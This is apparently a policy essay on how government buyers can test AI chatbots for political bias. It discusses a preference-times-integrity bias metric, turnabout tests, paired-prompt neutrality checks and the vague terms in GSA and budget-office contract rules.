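Suppose preference and integrity both run from 0 to 1. A model with a strong preference of 0.4 and an integrity of 0.9 has a bias of 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. A model with a preference of 0.1 and an integrity of 0.4 has a bias of 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so it counts as more biased even though its preference is only a quarter as strong. The idea is that if a model handles evidence well, its lean probably reflects the evidence.

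Multiplying a model's preference by its lack of integrity is a reasonable way to measure bias on questions of fact, but it goes wrong on questions of value. A model with perfect integrity has a bias of zero whatever it prefers. It could know exactly how many jobs a $15 minimum wage would eliminate, forecast prices perfectly, and still tell every user that the higher pay is worth the loss, though no evidence supports that judgment over its opposite. A model that invents falsehoods to flatter both camps equally also scores zero, because its preferences cancel out. Buyers would do better to look at the two measurements separately, which the framework also allows, and to ignore the product.

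The most useful part for a buyer is what Rozado and Tetlock call a turnabout test. The tester gives a model the same material twice and changes only the political cue. Because the tester supplies the evidence, they can make it equally good for both sides, whereas with ordinary paired prompts one side may have better evidence to cite.

Rozado's update on the project reports results for thirty models. In one group of experiments, the models assessed items such as mathematical proofs, computer code, paintings and CVs, each attributed to a person on the left or the right. They favoured the left only modestly on average, and more capable models did so less. In another group, they assessed political material, such as research designs, news articles, the behaviour of protesters and data on whether a policy worked. Here they favoured the left more, and more capable models showed no comparable improvement.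 Telling the models to ignore irrelevant political cues, or to reason for longer, reduced the asymmetry but didn't remove it.

Some of the asymmetry on the political material may have a more innocent explanation. A proof is valid or invalid whoever wrote it, so any change in the mark is a mistake. But if a hundred good studies find small job losses and a new one finds enormous losses, a careful reader will suspect an error in the new one, even if its design looks as good as the others'. A model that does the same is taking the earlier evidence into account. This explanation doesn't apply when the task is to read a trend off a table, because the answer is in the table. Task-by-task results would show how much of the asymmetry remains once the excusable cases are set aside. Rozado also plans to give some of the tasks to people, which would show whether the models are worse than the officials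 who might otherwise do the work.

### What a contracting officer can check

Suppose a labour department officer is buying a chatbot to answer staff questions about wages. Her contract must require compliance with both Unbiased AI Principles, and she has the documents listed in the budget office's memo M-26-04.

| Requirement | What would show a breach | What the documents offer | What an added test could supply |
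|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Wrong or overconfident answers to factual questions | General benchmark scores | Questions on the agency's own subject, with a checked answer key |
| Objective | Stricter standards for evidence that one side dislikes | Nothing directly | Turnabout tests |
| Neutral | Worse replies to one side's requests | Paired-prompt results from some vendors, or on request | New pairs, with failures counted for each side |
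| Nonpartisan | Different treatment when only the party changes | Perhaps the same results | Identical requests with the parties or politicians swapped |
| No judgments "intentionally" encoded | An instruction, a guideline for raters, or a witness | System prompts, on request | The same test with and without the system prompt |

Truthfulness is the easiest property for her to check. The vendor's model card will probably report how often the model answers general questions correctly, but she can't infer much from that about its accuracy on overtime rules. She can write several hundred questions of her own, with answers from statutes and official statistics. For economics she could borrow the method of *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026), which compared 15 models with a panel of leading economists on 885 propositions. The models mostly agreed with the direction of the experts' consensus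 but did worse where the experts were divided. She should therefore score the model against the consensus only where there is one, and elsewhere check that it reports the disagreement. She would also have to leave out propositions about what the government ought to do.

The contract texts do not define "objective". If a buyer reads it as detachment, she could show the model two equally sound studies of the minimum wage, one finding job losses and the other finding none, and ask it to criticise the methods. If the model finds serious flaws only in the study that found job losses, it is not detached, unless it can cite other evidence that makes that finding implausible. A vendor could still argue that "objective" means something else.

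To test neutrality, the buyer can run 300 new pairs of requests. If none fails, she can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%, at least for requests like those she wrote. If 12 fail, the observed rate is 4%, but the memo doesn't define what rate counts as a breach. If 11 of those 12 failures hurt employers, she has good evidence of a lean against them, but the memo doesn't define how much lean is too much either.

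If "nonpartisan" adds anything to "neutral", it is a narrower demand. A model that always favours labour unions takes a side on an issue without necessarily favouring a party. To test for partisanship, the officer could ask the model to summarise the same wage bill twice, naming a Republican sponsor once and a Democratic one once. Only the sponsor differs, so a harsher summary for one party is hard to excuse. This is one of the cleanest tests available to her, but it covers only a small part of what people mean by political bias.

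Intent is the hardest to prove. The best evidence would be the guidelines the developer gave its raters, which the memo doesn't specifically mention. Vought also advises agencies against demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, so the officer can't examine or retrain the model herself. She can, however, request the system prompt and compare the model's behaviour with and without it. If the model leans only when the prompt is present, the prompt caused the lean, and its text may show whether anyone intended it. If the model also leans without the prompt, the lean came from training, and testing its replies won't show whether the developer intended it.

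The memo requires vendors to provide a way of reporting bad outputs, so the buyer will receive complaints from annoyed users, each about a single reply. A single reply can prove that the model said something false, but not that it treats two sides unequally. To test for unequal treatment, the buyer would have to send the original request and a version with the sides swapped, several times each, because replies vary by chance.

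Vought's remedies are better suited to enforcing documentation requirements than to policing a model's behaviour. He tells agencies to make the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a problem. Read literally, those requirements are the lists of documents. An agency can easily prove that a model card is missing, but it will struggle to prove that a model is biased unless the contract defines what counts as a biased model.

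### Vague terms and hidden tests

Contractors made a similar complaint about GSA's June draft. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that GSA received more than 75 comments, and that companies warned they might look for government work outside GSA because of vague definitions such as "unbiased AI principles". The software company Palantir objected to being responsible for every aspect of another firm's "probabilistic" system. Such a system picks its words partly by chance and will sometimes give a bad answer, so no vendor can keep a contract that forbids every biased reply. A contract could instead set a maximum failure rate on a described kind of test, which a vendor could meet and which would also define "neutral".

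GSA's final policy kept the agency's right to run automated assessments. Unlike the vendor's documents, these let officials test the product as the agency has configured it, on questions the developer has never seen and so can't have trained on. Anthropic measured Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, for example, but an agency will usually add one. A product's answers can also change quickly, as America.gov's answers about the 2020 election did within a day.

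If a hidden benchmark flags a model, however, the vendor can't tell whether the model or the grader is biased. A grader like those that Zahraei and colleagues studied could fail an even-handed system, and officials who wrote prompts only about one side's dogmas would find only that side's faults. *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* argues that neither companies nor the government can manage this testing alone. The paper comes from an evaluation business that would profit from the work, but an outside evaluator could keep the questions secret from both. GSA could also address much of the problem itself by publishing the definition of bias, the grading instructions, the pass mark and a few sample questions, and by letting the vendor see the failed replies before it suspends the model.
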